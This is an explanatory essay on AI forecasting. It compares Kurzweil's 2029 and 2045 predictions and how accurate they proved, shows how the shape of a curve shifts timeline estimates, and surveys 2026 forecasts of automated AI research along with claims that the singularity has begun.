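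Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, and the date has held up well so far. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast was about 2060. Forecasters on the website Metaculus favored the 2040s or 2050s while he was drafting his 2024 book, agreed with him on 2029 by May 2022, and later moved their forecast to as early as 2026. This shift is evidence that his date was reasonable, but not evidence for the law of accelerating returns, because the forecasters were responding to new AI systems.

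### Sixteen years between the milestones

Sixteen years from human-level AI to the Singularity is a slow takeoff by the standards of current forecasts. The best-known example of a fast one is *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario as going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

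Kurzweil's account gives reasons to expect a takeoff faster than sixteen years. He wrote in 2001 that a machine that reached human level would "necessarily soar past it", because machines can copy what they learn to each other in seconds. In a Q&A about his 2005 book, he calls human-level AI "just the precursor" and expects it to redesign itself in ever shorter cycles. But his calculation of 2045 extends a curve fitted to twentieth-century computers, which people designed, and includes no term for AI taking over the design work.

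Part of the gap comes from how Kurzweil defines the Singularity. According to the publisher's description of his 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, so the takeoff in the usual sense could last from a year to a decade. The remaining years are for nanotechnology and devices that connect brains to computers. Surgeons would have to test such devices in patients, and faster research shortens that kind of step least. A one-year intelligence explosion in software would therefore be compatible with a Singularity in 2045.

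Forecasts of very short takeoffs have also lengthened slightly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added training time for each new model, which their earlier forecasts had left out. Halstead also allowed a one-in-four chance that overlooked steps would make the takeoff last at least six months.

### Kurzweil's forecasting record

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil scored 147 of the predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a few years. His score of 86% combines the first two groups.

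Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and reported it in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A second group rated them through Youtopia, a website that awarded points for volunteer work.

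Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who had to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic moved many classes and meetings online. The percentages for that year come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Who scored | Year predicted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
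| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap for 2009 comes from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions. He had predicted that people would commonly wear personal computers in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, which allowed him to mark as correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard.

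Kurzweil's score also depends on how his predictions are counted. He predicted that cars would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats these as two statements, so one failed prediction about roads scores 50%. Counting statements separately can also lower his score. The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements for 2019, all about lifelike virtual meetings or touch, and a single wrong assumption about virtual reality could account for all five.

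Nobody asked other people in 1999 to make the same predictions, so the scores have no baseline. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for statements this specific. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

The software engineer Dan Luu was harsher in *futurist predictions*, finding 7% accuracy in Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and the programmer Steve Yegge 50%. Luu attributes the better forecasters' accuracy to detailed knowledge of their own field, but chose them from memory, which favours people whose successes are famous.

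These scores are an indirect test of the law of accelerating returns, because computing could have followed Kurzweil's curve exactly while people still preferred keyboards and ordinary phone calls. His graphs, which he considers his most important predictions, are a better test. By 2023, the curve he published in 2001 had overestimated the gain in computing per dollar by a factor of about 20.

The direction of Kurzweil's errors is more informative than their total number. Most of his failed predictions were of technologies that had not arrived yet. If progress had accelerated faster than he assumed, many of his predictions would have been too cautious. His predictions were also less accurate for 2019 than for 2009. An overestimated growth rate would produce this decline because the error compounds, but almost any forecaster does worse over twenty years than over ten.

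Luu gives a case where Kurzweil applied the law outside computing. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year and would be rising by more than a year per year within a decade. According to Luu, it was actually rising by 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. American life expectancy has risen at a roughly constant or slowing rate since 1950.

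A reader of Armstrong's assessment noticed that Kurzweil's predictions were least accurate on hardware and biology and much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation apps, which became good shortly before 2019. This pattern supports the 2029 forecast, which is mainly about software, more than the 2045 forecast, which depends on nanotechnology and brain implants.

### How the shape of the curve moves a date

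Forecasters who agree on the current pace of progress can still disagree by years about when AI will reach a milestone. Suppose some measure of AI must double ten more times to reach it, and the first doubling takes six months. The table also covers the case where the milestone is twenty doublings away.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
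| The same time | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 8 years | 28.6 years |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits into five years, so a mistake about how many doublings away the milestone is hardly matters. The same mistake adds two decades if each doubling takes 10% longer.

Early data rarely distinguish these cases. After 18 months, the measure would have grown 10.5-fold with shortening doublings, eightfold with constant ones and 6.7-fold with lengthening ones. Measurements of AI are often too imprecise to tell these figures apart. The upper end of METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was more than four times its central estimate. A single unusually good model near the end of the record can also make a constant doubling time appear to shrink.

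Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expect progress to look exponential until AI comes close to automating all coding, and only then to speed up. A steady trend would not count against their view until shortly before the date they predict, so waiting for more data may not show in time whether they are right.

They also found that forecasters disagree strongly about how far the time horizon trend bends upwards, which leads to "vastly different predictions". Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough for full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. For these reasons they now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simple version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

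Time to automation = doubling time × log₂[(U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is the current uplift, and U₁ is the uplift at which a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. This takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

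With so few doublings to go, the starting point matters more than the shape of the curve. The wait would be 18 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and 25 months if each took 10% more. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that may have missed the most enthusiastic users of AI. Starting from that value, the same formula gives the spring of 2030.

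### Forecasts from 2026

Recent forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's dates in November. Three days later, Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel then hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects slower change.

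In June, the Forecasting Research Institute had published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
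| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
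| AI experts | The same | Median 2050 |

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates a lot. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the original scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His own median for a superhuman coder was later, in 2030. By February 2026, he and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

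Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The latest revision, in November, gives a unanimous forecast of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the team calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the team's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The team judges the speedup to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

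They tried several ways of extending the trend to a superhuman AI researcher:

| What they extrapolated | Type of trend | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI's judgement in choosing and designing experiments | Linear | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
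| How much each additional ECI point adds to the research speedup | Linear | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | Automation feeds back into research | February 2027 |

The feedback that Good and Kurzweil describe makes the date several months earlier, but even the methods that leave it out give dates no later than mid-2028. These forecasters think the milestone is so close that AI will reach it if recent progress simply continues.

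Their methods are not independent of each other. Most use data from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate or on what staff believe about their own productivity. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views.

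Naam questions the starting point. If the gap between tests and real work is as large as Naam's figures suggest, extrapolating from test scores predicts every milestone too early. This objection is stronger against time horizons than against METR's estimate, which does not rest on test scores alone.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel's forecast is now shorter, partly because of a stronger feedback in which AI automates AI research. AI's advances in mathematics were a major reason for the change. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field soon afterwards. The step from AI research to every other field is more doubtful, because many fields lack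 a quick test of success.

Others moved in the same direction. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. One of his reasons is a test in which AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight tasks from AI development. The best model beat the human baseline at about one-thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The test covers running experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing the problem. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains in AI's abilities within a year or two (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano, 2026).

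Some observers expect rapid progress but are more cautious. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the default. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028.

Erdil's median forecast for full automation is about 2040, but he also gives a 20% chance of an explosion within little more than two years. This combination makes sense if he takes seriously both a future in which the feedback takes hold soon and one in which automation takes decades. It would be hard to explain if he expected progress to follow one smooth curve, so the median alone can mislead. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that either one made urgent preparation necessary.

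The 2047 and 2050 dates are for a harder milestone than automated AI research, because AI must beat strong professionals in every occupation on the list. The respondents answered in April and May, before the year's largest results in mathematics and before METR's report. Their medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a government pause could make its dates wrong even if its underlying model is correct.

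Even after allowing for these differences, a gap of about twenty years remains. Someone who expects AI research to speed itself up, and the results to spread to every kind of expertise, will get dates before 2030. A forecast in the late 2040s requires this feedback to be weak, or many professional tasks to remain hard to automate long after AI has mastered coding and mathematics.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

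In 2026, several business leaders said that the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payment company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered it "as of January 1st". Elon Musk had said much the same in January, as had OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. Clark told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Hassabis was more guarded and said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

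The Collisons, who called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", used it to mean a change in business. From January, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. The typical new customer in 2026 earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Stripe's figures could partly reflect its own popularity, but an analysis of US Census Bureau data also found that one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed fairly flat. This fits the idea that AI agents do work that founders used to hire people for. It is evidence of a sudden rise in the number of businesses, which could level off, rather than of accelerating change.

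Clark meant that AI speeds up scientific progress until people struggle to keep up, a definition he took from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term in 1993. Mathematics comes close to meeting this definition. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. Few other sciences can check results as quickly, so this has not happened across research as a whole.

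Kurzweil's threshold for the Singularity is far higher. Under his 2005 definition, the machines built in the year it occurs have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, or about 10³⁵ calculations per second. At the prices and doubling time in his 2024 book, $1 trillion would buy about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations per second in 2026, roughly a fortieth of the capacity of all human brains.
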